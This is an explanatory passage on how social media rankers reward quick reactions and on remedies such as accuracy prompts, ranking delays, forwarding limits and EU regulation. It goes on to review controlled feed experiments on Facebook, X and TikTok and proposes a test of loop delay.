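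The researchers then sent private messages to 5,379 Twitter users who had shared links to Breitbart or Infowars, two sites that fact-checkers rated untrustworthy. Each message asked the user to judge the accuracy of one non-political headline. Over the following day, the average quality of the news sources these users shared rose by about 5 per cent.

Later studies found small effects in the same direction. Roozenbeek, Freeman and van der Linden (2021) tried to repeat an earlier experiment of this kind about COVID-19 headlines. They found no effect with their first 701 participants, but a small one in the pooled data after they recruited 882 more. Pennycook and Rand (2022) combined 20 of their own experiments, with 26,863 participants, and found that accuracy prompts reduced intentions to share false headlines by about 10 per cent relative to a control group.

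It is easier to change what people say they would share in a survey than what they share on a platform. *Reducing misinformation sharing at scale using digital accuracy prompt ads* (2024), by Hause Lin and colleagues, describes a test on 33 million Facebook users, some of whom saw an advertisement reminding them to think about accuracy. Among people who had shared misinformation in the previous week, those who saw the reminder were 2.6 per cent less likely than those who didn't to share any in the next hour.

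The same paper also reports a test on about 76,000 Twitter users, who saw three reminders a day for more than a week. Among active users with a history of sharing misinformation, the chance of sharing low-quality content fell by 3.7 to 6.3 per cent, depending on the measure. The reminders evidently kept working beyond the first few days. Neither test shows what happens after months of reminders, when most people have probably learned to scroll past them.

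Asking people for reasons takes more effort and may have a larger effect. Lisa Fazio (2020) asked 501 people how much they wanted to share various headlines, and had half of them first explain how they knew that each headline was true or false. Explaining made people less willing to share false headlines and had no effect on true ones. A platform could hardly ask for a written explanation for every share, but it might ask for one on a few posts that are spreading fast.

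Prompts also work better when the platform has a specific doubt about a post. In 2021, TikTok began labelling videos whose claims fact-checkers could not confirm, and asking people who tried to share one whether they were sure. In TikTok's test, sharing fell by 24 per cent and likes by 7 per cent. The warning may account for much of the difference, since it gave people new information as well as a pause.

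These experiments all concern factual claims. An opinion such as "Cities should ban bicycles from main roads" is neither true nor false, so asking about its accuracy makes no sense. A prompt shown with hot takes would have to ask something else, such as "Will you still want to have shared this tomorrow?", and the accuracy studies don't show whether people would answer that honestly or at all.

### Delay inside the ranker

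A platform can add delay at several points, but most of the proposals have had little testing of whether people like the resulting feed.

| Change | What it delays | State of the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Longer attribution window | Recording that someone did not react | Tests on advertising data measure prediction, not what users value |
| Less frequent updates | The effect of all reactions on the ranker | Company tests measure prediction, not what users value |
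| Exposure limit until slower signals arrive | Wide distribution of new posts | Snapchat uses a version based on human review; a version that waits for considered judgements is a proposal |
| Review of fast-spreading posts | Further spread of a few posts | Facebook has used it; published tests are simulations |
| Forwarding limit | Copying a message to many chats | In use on WhatsApp, with company figures and modelling |

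The first two changes differ from simply making the ranker late, since a uniform delay may leave the order of posts unchanged. In the earlier calculation, post A's 50 reactions all arrive within a minute, while post B's 80 arrive over several hours. If the platform counts reactions after ten minutes but waits another hour before using the count, A still gets 918 of the next 1,000 showings. If it instead waits an hour before counting, B has about 27 reactions, and A gets about 653 showings. The platform has to use the wait to collect slower reactions, and in this example B would need about 2.8 hours to catch up.

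Batched updates, where the platform saves up reactions and trains on them all at a fixed time, give some posts much longer than others to collect reactions before the first count. Suppose A and B come out together at a random time of day. With one update at midnight, they have an average of 12 hours before the first count. But if they come out after about 9.10 in the evening, which happens 12 per cent of the time, A is still ahead at that count. The mistake then lasts until the next midnight, which could be half the life of a post that circulates for 48 hours. With updates every six hours, A would be ahead at the first count 47 per cent of the time, but the platform would correct the mistake sooner.

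A minimum age would avoid this lottery. The platform could update as often as it liked but ignore reactions to a post until the post was, say, three hours old. Until then, it would rank the post by predictions from its text and author. It could still act on reports immediately, since there is little reason to delay action against a scam. A minimum age would also preserve most of the accuracy that a platform loses by updating its whole model less often. No company seems to have published a test of such a rule on a live social feed.

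Setting a minimum age before posts can spread helps only if slower reactions give the platform new information. If people who reply angrily on Monday would also reply angrily on Wednesday, waiting until Wednesday only adds more angry replies to the count.

### Holding back new or fast-spreading posts

An exposure limit lets a platform show a new post to some people while it waits to learn more about the post. Snapchat has a strict version for Spotlight, its feed of public videos. In testimony to the US Senate in October 2021, Jennifer Stout, a vice president at Snap, said that software checked every video before anyone saw it, and that a person reviewed it before more than 25 people could see it. Snap's reviewers look for rule-breaking, but a platform could use the same kind of limit while it waits for survey answers or bridging scores.

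A scam that reaches 1,000 people a minute reaches 180,000 in three hours. If the platform limited each post to 5,000 people for its first three hours, the scam would reach 175,000 fewer people in that time. But the limit would also apply to a flood warning spreading at the same speed, and 175,000 people would hear about the flood too late or from someone else. The platform could exempt emergency services and established news organisations, but the first useful post about a flood may come from a bystander.

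A three-hour limit on the spread of new posts would hinder corrections more than the rumours they correct. If a rumour starts at noon and somebody disproves it at three o'clock, the rumour can spread freely for the next three hours while the correction is still limited. To prevent this, the platform would have to treat a correction as being as old as the post it corrects, which requires a way to recognise corrections that people can't exploit by labelling their own provocative opinions as corrections.

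Review triggers affect fewer posts. In 2020, the Center for American Progress, a US think tank, proposed "circuit breakers" for posts that spread unusually fast, named after the rules that halt trading when a stock market falls sharply. The ranker stops promoting such a post while someone reviews it, but people can still find and share it.

Human review is practical here because few posts spread widely. If a platform gets 10 million posts a day and 1 in 10,000 crosses the threshold, reviewers would have 1,000 posts to check. At ten minutes each, that would take about 21 people working eight-hour shifts. If the threshold were lowered so that 1 post in 100 crossed it, the platform would need about 2,100 people.

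Whether the pause is worth it depends on how many of the fast-spreading posts are harmful. If 1 in 10 is, pausing them all makes sense only if a view of a harmful post does more than nine times as much damage as delaying a view of a good one. That may be true of a fake cure during an epidemic. It probably isn't true of a rude opinion about bicycles, so review triggers are a poor fit for provocative opinions unless the pause is very short or the trigger accurately picks out harmful posts.

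The best-known use of such a pause shows how it can go wrong. In October 2020, Facebook reduced the distribution of a *New York Post* story about emails from a laptop that had belonged to Hunter Biden, the son of the presidential candidate, while it waited for fact-checkers. Mark Zuckerberg told the podcaster Joe Rogan in 2022 that the reduction lasted five to seven days. Other newspapers later authenticated some of the emails. The election was three weeks away, so a delay that long took up a large part of the time in which the story could matter to voters.

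In *Combining interventions to reduce the spread of viral misinformation*, Bak-Coleman and colleagues (2022) used a model fitted to millions of tweets about the 2020 election to estimate the effect of circuit breakers. They concluded that circuit breakers, prompts and account bans were each unlikely to do much alone, but that combining modest versions of several could substantially reduce the spread of misinformation. The result comes from a simulated platform and assumes that the company can identify the misinformation.

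### WhatsApp's forwarding limits

WhatsApp doesn't rank private messages, so they spread only when people forward them. That makes it a good place to study delays in spreading separately from delays in ranking.

In July 2018, after mobs in India killed people over rumours spread on the app, WhatsApp limited forwarding to 20 chats at a time, and to five in India. It extended the five-chat limit worldwide in January 2019. Since April 2020, users have been able to forward a message to only one chat at a time if it has already passed through a chain of at least five forwards. Each forwarded message carries a counter, so this limit works even though WhatsApp can't read the messages.

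WhatsApp said that the limit of five reduced forwarding by 25 per cent, and that the limit of one reduced the number of highly forwarded messages by 70 per cent. Both figures come from the company's own comparisons over time. The second covers the first weeks of the pandemic, when people's messaging habits were changing for other reasons. People can copy a text into a new message, which resets the counter, so part of the drop may come from messages that WhatsApp no longer recognised as forwarded.

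A simple calculation shows when a limit delays a message and when it stops one. Each round of forwarding multiplies the number of new recipients by

chats allowed × share of recipients who forward the message

Suppose each chat has one other person in it, and 30 per cent of recipients forward the message to as many chats as they can.

| Chats allowed | New recipients per recipient | Rounds until a single round reaches a million people |
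|---|---|---|
| 20 | 6 | 8 |
| 5 | 1.5 | 35 |
| 1 | 0.3 | Never |

If a round takes an hour, cutting the limit from 20 chats to five lengthens the spread from eight hours to about a day and a half, which gives fact-checkers time to respond. With a limit of one, the message dies out. The limit is less effective when 90 per cent of recipients forward the message, because a limit of five then delays the spread by only a few hours, to ten hours. Groups weaken the limit further. If people can forward a message to one group of 100 members, and 3 per cent of the members forward it again, each recipient leads to three more, and the message reaches a million people in the 13th round alone.

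Melo, Vieira and colleagues found the same pattern with a more realistic model in *Can WhatsApp Counter Misinformation by Limiting Message Forwarding?* (2019). They collected data from public WhatsApp groups in Brazil, India and Indonesia and simulated the spread of a message with a model from epidemiology. Forwarding limits could slow a message by up to a factor of ten, but they didn't stop highly viral messages from spreading through public groups.

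Like an exposure limit, a forwarding limit restricts flood warnings as much as hasty opinions. But it doesn't require anyone to judge the message, and people can still send it to those who most need it, one chat at a time. Facebook went further in a 2020 experiment that removed all reshared posts from some users' feeds.

### What the EU wants TikTok to change

European regulators have begun to ask for some of these changes under the Digital Services Act, which requires very large platforms to assess the risks their design creates and take effective measures against them. In February 2026, the European Commission preliminarily found that TikTok's addictive design broke these rules (*Commission preliminarily finds TikTok's addictive design in breach*, 2026). It cited infinite scroll, autoplay, push notifications and the personalised recommender, and argued that a constant supply of new videos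 shifts people's brains into "autopilot mode". It also accused TikTok of disregarding signs of compulsive use, such as how long minors spend on the app at night and how often people open it.

The Commission objects to TikTok's existing tools mainly because they slow people down too little. It found the time-management tools easy to dismiss. It wants TikTok to disable infinite scroll over time, introduce effective screen-time breaks, including at night, and adapt its recommender. Stokel-Walker (2026) reports in *The EU Wants to Label 'Addictive Design' a Systemic Risk* that TikTok called the findings "categorically false and entirely meritless".

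There is some evidence that breaks can have a lasting effect. Grüning, Riedel and Lorenz-Spreen (2023) studied "one sec", an app that makes people wait for a moment when they try to open another app and then asks if they still want to. The 280 users in the study gave up 36 per cent of their attempts, and by the sixth week they were making 37 per cent fewer attempts than in the first. But Riedel developed the app, and the users had installed it because they wanted to use their phones less. People who haven't chosen the delay, such as teenagers given a compulsory break on TikTok, may just wait for it to end.

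In November 2026, the Commission added preliminary findings about the feed itself. In *EU accuses TikTok of trapping users in harmful ‘rabbit holes’*, Martin (2026) reports that, according to officials, EU regulators had never before directly challenged a major social media platform's engagement-based recommender. The case concerns legal videos on subjects such as dieting and sadness that seem harmless one at a time but may do harm through repetition. Investigators examined internal documents and about 20,000 videos. They concluded that refreshing the feed helps only briefly and that tapping "not interested" stops working after a while.

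The Commission asked TikTok to give more weight to what people explicitly say they want and to stop relying on viewing time, according to *EU says 'rabbit hole' video feeds on TikTok violate its digital rules* (Chan, 2026). That would change which signals the ranker counts, but it wouldn't make the ranker respond more slowly. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner in charge, did describe the problem as a loop in which every scroll or like brings more of the same. "Adapting" the recommender, the term used in the February findings, could include lengthening the delay in that loop, but none of the specific changes the Commission has announced would lengthen it.

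TikTok already tries to limit repetition by not showing similar videos in a row, which it calls dispersion. The Commission considers this ineffective. Isola (2026), in *Can the EU Make TikTok Take Responsibility for Its Rabbit Holes?*, points out that TikTok's risk report supports dispersion by citing the number of videos removed for breaking TikTok's rules, even though dispersion deals with videos that don't break them. Better evidence would be how often people still get a fifth video on the same theme.

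TikTok may have better evidence than it has published. According to Martin, an internal review showed that the company had withheld changes meant to prevent repeated exposure to harmful subjects from a control group of about 10 per cent of users. Comparing that group with everyone else could show whether the changes worked. Such tests also raise an ethical problem, and US senators have demanded answers from TikTok because a 16-year-old who took his own life in 2022 was in the control group.

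The February case remained unresolved in November. The findings are preliminary, and TikTok can examine the evidence and contest them before the Commission decides. The Commission could then fine the company up to 6 per cent of its annual worldwide revenue. *EU-Kommission entdeckt bei TikTok das Kaninchenloch* (2026), by the German digital rights group Zentrum für Digitalrechte und Demokratie, counts the November findings as the fifth set in the proceedings against TikTok and notes that the company has so far avoided far-reaching consequences. In July, Euronews' *EU demands Facebook and Instagram dismantle 'addictive' design features* (2026) covered the Commission's preliminary findings about addictive design on those two platforms.

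Two proposed laws would make some of these demands explicit. The KIDS Act, which the Commission proposed in September 2026, would forbid platforms to recommend content to children based solely on engagement signals. It would also limit those aged 13 to 15 to an hour of screen time a day and let them use social media only through a parent's account (Smalley, 2026, *European Commission set to push social media restrictions, safety requirements into law*). The Digital Fairness Act, proposed in November, would let people of any age turn off addictive features (Stanciuc, 2026, *Digital Fairness Act*). Parliament and the member states still have to agree to both laws, and the Digital Fairness Act would apply only 12 months after it entered into force (EU Internet Law & Policy Blog, 2026, *The Digital Fairness Act*).

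An off switch will probably do less than a new default, because few people use the controls they already have. Compulsory rules also ease companies' fear of slowing down alone. If one platform holds back new posts for three hours and a rival doesn't, people who want to follow a football match will go to the rival, and advertisers may follow. A rule that binds both platforms removes that risk. The Digital Services Act only partly removes it, because its duties to assess and reduce systemic risks apply to very large platforms, and a smaller competitor could keep a faster loop until it grew to that size.

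## Testing a changed feed on real users

Before a company slows its loop or changes its weights for everyone, it can try the change on some users. In an A/B test, software randomly gives some people the new feed and leaves the rest with the old one, so later differences between the groups come from the feed or from chance. Letting people choose would bias the comparison, because those who volunteer for a calmer feed probably differ from those who don't.

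Large platforms run between 10,000 and more than 100,000 experiments a year, according to *Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026), which draws on a workshop with 26 specialists from 15 platforms and four universities. Most tests last two weeks or less. Scoring such short tests on engagement can lead a platform to reject a change that users would prefer.

### What two weeks can miss

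A change in ranking can take about a month to reach half of its long-run effect on how many people use a social media app each day, Sigerson and colleagues report. Suppose a platform cuts back on clickbait. At first, 1 per cent fewer people open the app each day because less is tempting them back. As users learn that the feed has become more worthwhile, the change gradually adds 2 per cent. The net effect after t days is

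−1% + 2% × (1 − 2^(−t/30))

| Days since the change | Effect on that day | Average effect so far |
|---|---|---|
| 14 | −0.45% | −0.71% |
| 30 | 0 | −0.44% |
| 60 | +0.50% | −0.08% |
| 90 | +0.75% | +0.16% |
| 180 | +0.97% | +0.53% |

A company that tested this change for two weeks would reject it, and one that looked only at the average would still see a small loss after two months.

Tests on real users have also found short-term and long-term effects that went in opposite directions. When YouTube lowered the ranking of videos it classed as "trashy" or tabloid-style, watch time was down 0.5 per cent after three weeks, but after three months it had recovered and risen above that of the comparison group. When Facebook removed several quality measures, including one against clickbait, from some users' rankings, those users were more active after a month but less active after two years.

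Such reversals are rare. In 200 Netflix tests, the decision at two weeks would have matched the decision at two months 95 per cent of the time, though two months may also be too short. But the workshop participants said reversals are more common in a few areas, including changes to content quality signals. Most attempts to reduce the advantage of quick reactions are changes of that kind.

A longer test doesn't help if the company still measures only engagement, because users can spend more time per session while getting less out of it, as in the potato-chip model.

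### Choosing what to measure and whom to assign

Time spent and days active show how much use the company loses from a change and whether people are leaving. To learn whether the feed got better, the platform also needs ratings that people give after some thought. It could pick a few posts at random from what each person saw yesterday, including posts the person scrolled past, and ask whether each was worth the time. Software can label how hostile the posts shown to each group are, and people can check a sample of the labels. The platform should also track what participants post.

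A platform testing a changed feed should choose one main outcome in advance. If it measures ten independent outcomes and uses the usual 5 per cent threshold, there is about a 40 per cent chance that at least one will look significant even if the change had no effect.

Ratings need large groups because the effects are small. A common rule of thumb for the number of answers needed in each group is

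16 ÷ (effect in SD)²

A platform needs about 4,400 answers per group to detect an effect of 0.06 standard deviations, the size of Twitter users' overall preference for the ranked timeline in 2023. If 5 per cent of people respond, the platform has to ask 89,000 people in each group.

Most tests assign individual users to a feed, which can measure how readers respond but not how authors do. Suppose 1 per cent of users get a feed that halves the exposure of one author's hot takes. The author loses 0.5 per cent of their views and has no reason to write differently.

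Assigning whole communities instead, as a test of authors requires, takes many more people, because members of a community resemble each other. In communities of m people whose outcomes have a correlation of r, the required sample grows by a factor of

1 + (m − 1) × r

With 1,000 people per community and a correlation of only 0.01 within communities, the effective sample size shrinks by a factor of about 11, so a test on 100,000 people is as informative as one on about 9,000 separate individuals.

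### Facebook and Instagram in 2020

Meta's researchers and outside academics together designed the best-known feed experiments, which ran from late September to late December 2020, around the US presidential election. For *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior in an election campaign?*, Guess, Malhotra and colleagues (2023) moved some consenting Facebook and Instagram users to a chronological feed. In a companion experiment, about 23,000 Facebook users got a feed without reshared posts, according to Princeton SPIA (2023).

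The table gives the Facebook results, mostly from *A Primer on the Meta 2020 US Election Research Studies* (Iyer, 2023). The control group kept the ordinary feed.

| | Chronological feed | No reshared posts |
|---|---|---|
| Time on Facebook | Much less | About 5% less |
| Share of posts from politically like-minded sources (control: 53.7%) | 48.1% | 51.1% |
| Share of posts from sources on the other side (control: 20.7%) | 18.7% | 19.7% |
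| Content from untrustworthy sources | Up by more than two thirds | Down |
| Political polarisation | No detectable change | No detectable change |

The chronological feed also cut uncivil content on Facebook by almost half, which fits the case against engagement-based ranking. But it showed users more untrustworthy content.

People may also have used Facebook less because the new feed was unfamiliar, though other evidence suggests that this isn't the main reason. Several platforms have kept some users on mostly chronological feeds for much longer, and Cunningham and colleagues report that those users' time spent and retention stayed lower for months or years.

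The participants weren't typical users. Iyer reports that only 1.3 per cent of the people who saw the invitation to the reshare study took part, and that its control group spent 73 per cent more time on Facebook than the average US user. The researchers weighted the results to correct for some of these differences, but they couldn't adjust for traits that nobody had measured.

### The dispute over the control group

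If the old feed changes during a test, the new feed can look better or worse by comparison. Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues (2024) point out in *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?* that Meta made 63 temporary "break-glass" changes to Facebook's ranking during the experiment by Guess and colleagues, who did not report the changes. These were meant to make untrustworthy news less visible after the election. In another Meta dataset, Bagchi and colleagues found that the untrustworthy share of news views fell by about 24 per cent.

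The original study found 40.9 per cent less untrustworthy content in the ordinary feed than in the chronological one, so for every 100 untrustworthy posts in the chronological feed, the ordinary feed had about 59. If the temporary changes were in force throughout the experiment and caused the whole 24 per cent drop, the ordinary feed would have had roughly 78 without them (59 ÷ 0.76). The chronological feed would then have had about 29 per cent more untrustworthy content than the ordinary feed, instead of 69 per cent more.

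On these assumptions, the dispute affects the size of the result but not its direction. The drop actually began around 3 November, almost six weeks into the experiment, which would make the correction smaller. However, the two teams defined untrustworthy content differently, and Bagchi and colleagues note that a surge of election misinformation could have hidden part of the temporary changes' effect. Meta could settle much of the dispute by publishing the date and effect of each change. Anyone running a feed test should record the same details for changes to the control group's feed.

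### Turning X's algorithm on and off

Gauthier and colleagues ran their 2023 experiment without X's cooperation. They paid 4,965 users to stay for about seven weeks on the feed they were randomly assigned, either the algorithmic "For You" feed or the chronological one. Before the experiment, 76 per cent of participants used the algorithmic feed and the rest used the chronological one, so the assignment switched the algorithm off for some people and on for others. The table compares each of these groups with people who started on the same feed and stayed there.

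| Effect in SD | Algorithm switched on | Algorithm switched off |
|---|---|---|
| Engagement | +0.14 | −0.06 (could be chance) |
| Conservative opinions on policy and current news | +0.12 | +0.02 (could be chance) |
| Partisanship and hostility between parties | 0.00 | 0.00 |

Switching the algorithm on changed some opinions, but switching it off didn't change them back. The switch-off comparison had about 3,800 participants and the switch-on comparison only 1,200, so a small sample can't explain the lack of a reversal.

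The researchers attribute the asymmetry to people following conservative activists whom the algorithm had shown them, and continuing to see those accounts after leaving the algorithmic feed. Among the small group of participants who let the researchers record their feeds, the chronological feeds of those who had switched the algorithm on contained 60 per cent more posts by conservative accounts than the feeds of those who had never switched. People who had chosen the chronological feed before the experiment may also respond differently to an algorithm from people who hadn't, which would produce the same asymmetry.

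The feed data also bear on whether X favours arguments. Posts in the algorithmic feed had about five times as many comments as those in the chronological feed, but they also had nearly five times as many likes. X was selecting popular posts, and there was little sign that it favoured posts with many comments relative to their likes.

### Moving hostile posts down

Replacing a whole feed changes many things at once. In *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes*, Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024) changed the ranking of only one kind of post. Their browser extension intercepted the "For You" feed, sent the posts to an AI model and reordered them before the user saw them. *Reranking Social Media Feeds* (2024), a practical guide to this method, provides free code for other researchers to run similar tests without a platform's help.

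The study, published in *Science* in 2025, involved 1,256 US users in the summer of 2024, with three days of ordinary use and seven days of reranking. The model checked political posts for eight features, such as hostility to the other party or support for political violence, and flagged those with at least four. In one experiment, the extension moved flagged posts far down the feed. In the other, it added flagged posts taken from other participants' feeds.

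| Compared with an unchanged feed | Fewer hostile posts | More hostile posts |
|---|---|---|
| Warmth towards the other party after the experiment (0–100) | +2.1 | −2.5 |
| Anger while scrolling (0–100) | −5.1 | +5.1 |
| Sadness while scrolling (0–100) | −3.7 | +4.4 |

The effects on warmth are uncertain, and the margin of error for the first figure runs from 0.15 to 4.06. But both experiments moved warmth in the expected direction by similar amounts, which is reassuring. The survey after the experiment no longer showed the emotional effects. Three quarters of participants noticed no effect on their experience of X, so it is unlikely that many gave the answers they thought the researchers wanted.

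Neither experiment had a statistically clear effect on time spent, likes or reposts, though a larger study might find one. In an exploratory analysis, the flagged posts got no more engagement than moderate political posts. Political posts got more engagement than other posts. Engagement-based ranking may therefore promote hostility mainly by promoting political posts, and changing how the ranker treats angry replies might do less than critics expect.

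### Five rankers over six months

In *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026) used the same technique in a larger and longer experiment. They tested five alternative rankers on Facebook, Reddit and X with 9,386 US users between September 2024 and February 2025. Some rankers promoted posts that showed curiosity or compassion, or that supporters of both parties would probably find interesting. Others added reliable news or posts that challenged political stereotypes.

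Taken together, the rankers narrowed the gap between how warmly people felt towards their own party and towards the other one by about 1.5 points out of 100. Daily use fell by 0.37 minutes on Facebook and 0.2 minutes on Reddit, but rose by 0.32 minutes on X. A company may be wrong to assume that its current ranker maximizes the time people spend on its platform.

Participants also reported slightly worse experiences on the platforms, by 0.038 SD. Most of this decline came from the rankers that added news or challenged stereotypes, although adding news was also one of the two changes that clearly reduced polarisation. A ranker that promoted constructive posts and demoted toxic ones reduced polarisation with no clear fall in reported experience.

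The experiment covered only desktop browsers, and many people dropped out. More than 17,000 people installed the extension, but the final survey received fewer than 4,000 responses. Stray and colleagues found no sign that dropouts differed between the groups.

### A sleep reminder that kept people up

In the experiments so far, researchers decided how the feed would change. *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (Luo, Yao and Zhang, 2026) studies a case where the recommender may have made further changes itself.

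In spring 2022, one of China's largest short-video platforms wanted people to use it less at night. It asked 28 celebrities to record clips, mostly under 30 seconds long, telling viewers to go to bed. Between 1 and 5 a.m. for about a week, the ranker added a small bonus to these clips for a random 10 per cent of users. The bonus ended for each user once they received a clip. Luo and colleagues compared 100,000 of these users with 100,000 others.

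Late-night use rose by 14.75 per cent and total use by 2.18 per cent. Total use stayed up by about 1 per cent for six more weeks, and night use was still 3.6 per cent higher in the eighth week after the campaign.

The researchers think the platform had been showing some users too little celebrity content. The campaign showed them a celebrity, they watched, and the recommender learned from this and changed what it showed them later. Games, anime and sports gained a larger share of the feed, while books and cars lost some. The categories that gained tended to be those that had often appeared alongside celebrity content before the campaign. Use of live streams, which the video ranker doesn't control, did not change.

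A feedback loop may have turned a well-meant change into its opposite, but there may be another explanation. The share of celebrity videos rose by only 1.5 per cent during the campaign and 0.6 per cent afterwards, while the share of games rose by almost 4 per cent in both periods. If something about the clips kept people awake, they would do more of their viewing at night, when feeds may contain more games anyway. Comparing the two groups' feeds at the same hour would help to separate this effect from the ranker's learning. The platform could also show the clips to a third group but keep its reactions out of the ranker's data. If that group's use rose only during the campaign, the lasting effect in the original group would probably be due to learning.

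### Why attitudes change so little

In all these experiments, changing the feed changed what people saw. The effects on attitudes were small, absent or different from one group to another.

Duration alone seems a weak explanation for why the Meta experiments' results differ from those of Piccardi and colleagues, who found an effect after one week. The six-month experiment didn't find a larger one. The Meta project's leaders, Talia Stroud and Joshua Tucker, suggest in NYU Center for Social Media and Politics' *First Four Papers from US 2020 Facebook & Instagram Research Election Study* that the experiments may have been too short. They add that the platforms are decades old and aren't people's only source of information. A longer test could still matter for slow changes such as whom people follow.

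The new feed's content probably matters more. On Facebook, the chronological feed reduced uncivil content but increased political and untrustworthy content, and these changes may have pushed attitudes in opposite directions. Reranking hostile posts avoids this problem by leaving most of the feed unchanged. The asymmetry on X is another reason switching an algorithm off can appear harmless, since people keep following the accounts it led them to.

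The experiments also changed only some people's feeds, so a person on a chronological feed still saw posts that friends had found through the algorithm. In *Counterfactual assessment of social media interventions by separating exposure from engagement*, Pisani, Gravino and Prevedello (2026) used a simulation to estimate what happens when everyone switches. They fitted a model to retweets of Italian politicians and news outlets between 2018 and 2022. In the simulation, giving all users a chronological feed made the audiences of different outlets and politicians overlap more in every month and modestly reduced engagement. Accuracy prompts left the overlap essentially unchanged.

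That supports the idea that tests on individuals miss collective effects, but it doesn't show that attitudes would change. The model also treats the posts as fixed, so it leaves out the slow change Clementson describes in what people write.

Political attitudes are a poor main outcome for judging the advantage given to quick reactions, since a feed can get worse without changing anyone's opinions. Only the six-month experiment among these combined new rankers with a broad measure of people's experience, and that measure covered the previous two weeks, not particular posts.

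### How a change fails

A test should look for specific signs of failure while it runs.

| Failure | Sign in the data | What to check |
|---|---|---|
| Another quick signal takes over | Replies fall, quotes or photo taps rise, and next-day ratings stay flat | Which actions now supply most of the top posts' scores |
| Authors adapt | Ratings improve at first, then slip back while the ranker stays the same | Whether the same authors' newer posts do better on the new signal but no better with readers |
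| Users leave | The average rating rises while the number of active users falls | Ratings from everyone originally assigned, including people who left |
| Survey respondents are unrepresentative | Ratings rise, but people who ignore the survey hide more posts or return less often | Answers from a random sample of non-respondents, paid if necessary |
| The ranker learns something unintended | Unrelated topics gain or lose exposure, and the shift outlasts the test | A group whose reactions don't train the ranker |

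A changed feed can look successful merely because dissatisfied users have left. Suppose 600 of 1,000 users are satisfied with a feed and 400 are not. If a change drives away 200 of the dissatisfied users and affects nobody else, the share of users who are satisfied rises from 60 to 75 per cent, although no one is happier with the feed.

A test that assigns individual users to the old or new ranker will show little of how authors adapt to the change, so the platform may see that adaptation only after launch. To prepare, the platform can keep a small group of users on the old ranker for a year or more and continue to survey both that group and users on the new ranker.

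### An experiment on loop delay

None of these experiments varied how soon a platform acts on reactions. A platform with 400 million daily users could do so by randomly assigning 1 per cent of them, or 4 million people, to each of four groups for six months.

| Group | Time before a reaction can affect anyone's feed in the group |
|---|---|
| Fast | 5 minutes |
| Fast duplicate | 5 minutes |
| Hourly | 1 hour |
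| Daily | 24 hours |

Each group needs its own copy of the ranker, starting from the same parameters and learning only from that group's reactions. With a shared ranker, reactions from the fast groups would soon influence the daily group's feed. Luo and colleagues warn that the same leak in their experiment would make the measured effect too small. The duplicate group shows how far two rankers that start out identical drift apart by chance. If the two fast groups differ from each other as much as they differ from the daily group, the delay probably isn't the cause of the daily group's difference.

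Everything else has to stay the same, including the weights, the attribution window and the correction for late reactions. New posts must become available to all groups at the same time, or the daily group would get older posts as well as slower learning. Mutes and scam reports should also take effect immediately in every group.

The main outcome would be the next-day rating of randomly chosen posts. If the platform asks 150,000 people in each group and 5 per cent answer, it gets 7,500 answers per group, enough to detect a difference of about 0.05 standard deviations. The platform should also record the share of hot takes in each feed, hostility, time spent, days active, how many people leave and what participants post. If the gap between the current effect and the long-run effect halves each month, the test would capture 88 per cent of the long-run effect after three months and 98 per cent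 after six.

If short delays favour quick reactions, the fast groups should see the most hot takes and give the lowest ratings, with the hourly group in between. The difference should be greatest in a post's first few hours, before slower reactions arrive. If the fast groups give higher ratings, slowing the loop would make the feed worse. If the groups don't differ, the platform would do better to work on its weights.

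The groups would still share authors, who respond to reactions from all of them, and readers could see likes from other groups. Both would tend to shrink the differences between groups. A follow-up could assign whole countries or language communities to different delays, but with so few units it would detect only large effects.

Outside researchers could try a cheaper version with a browser extension that reorders each participant's feed using their own ranker. The ranker would learn from participants' reactions after five minutes in one group and after a day in the other. The platform's fast loop would still select the posts that reach the extension, so a finding of no difference would be hard to interpret. A clear difference, however, would give a platform good reason to run the full test.
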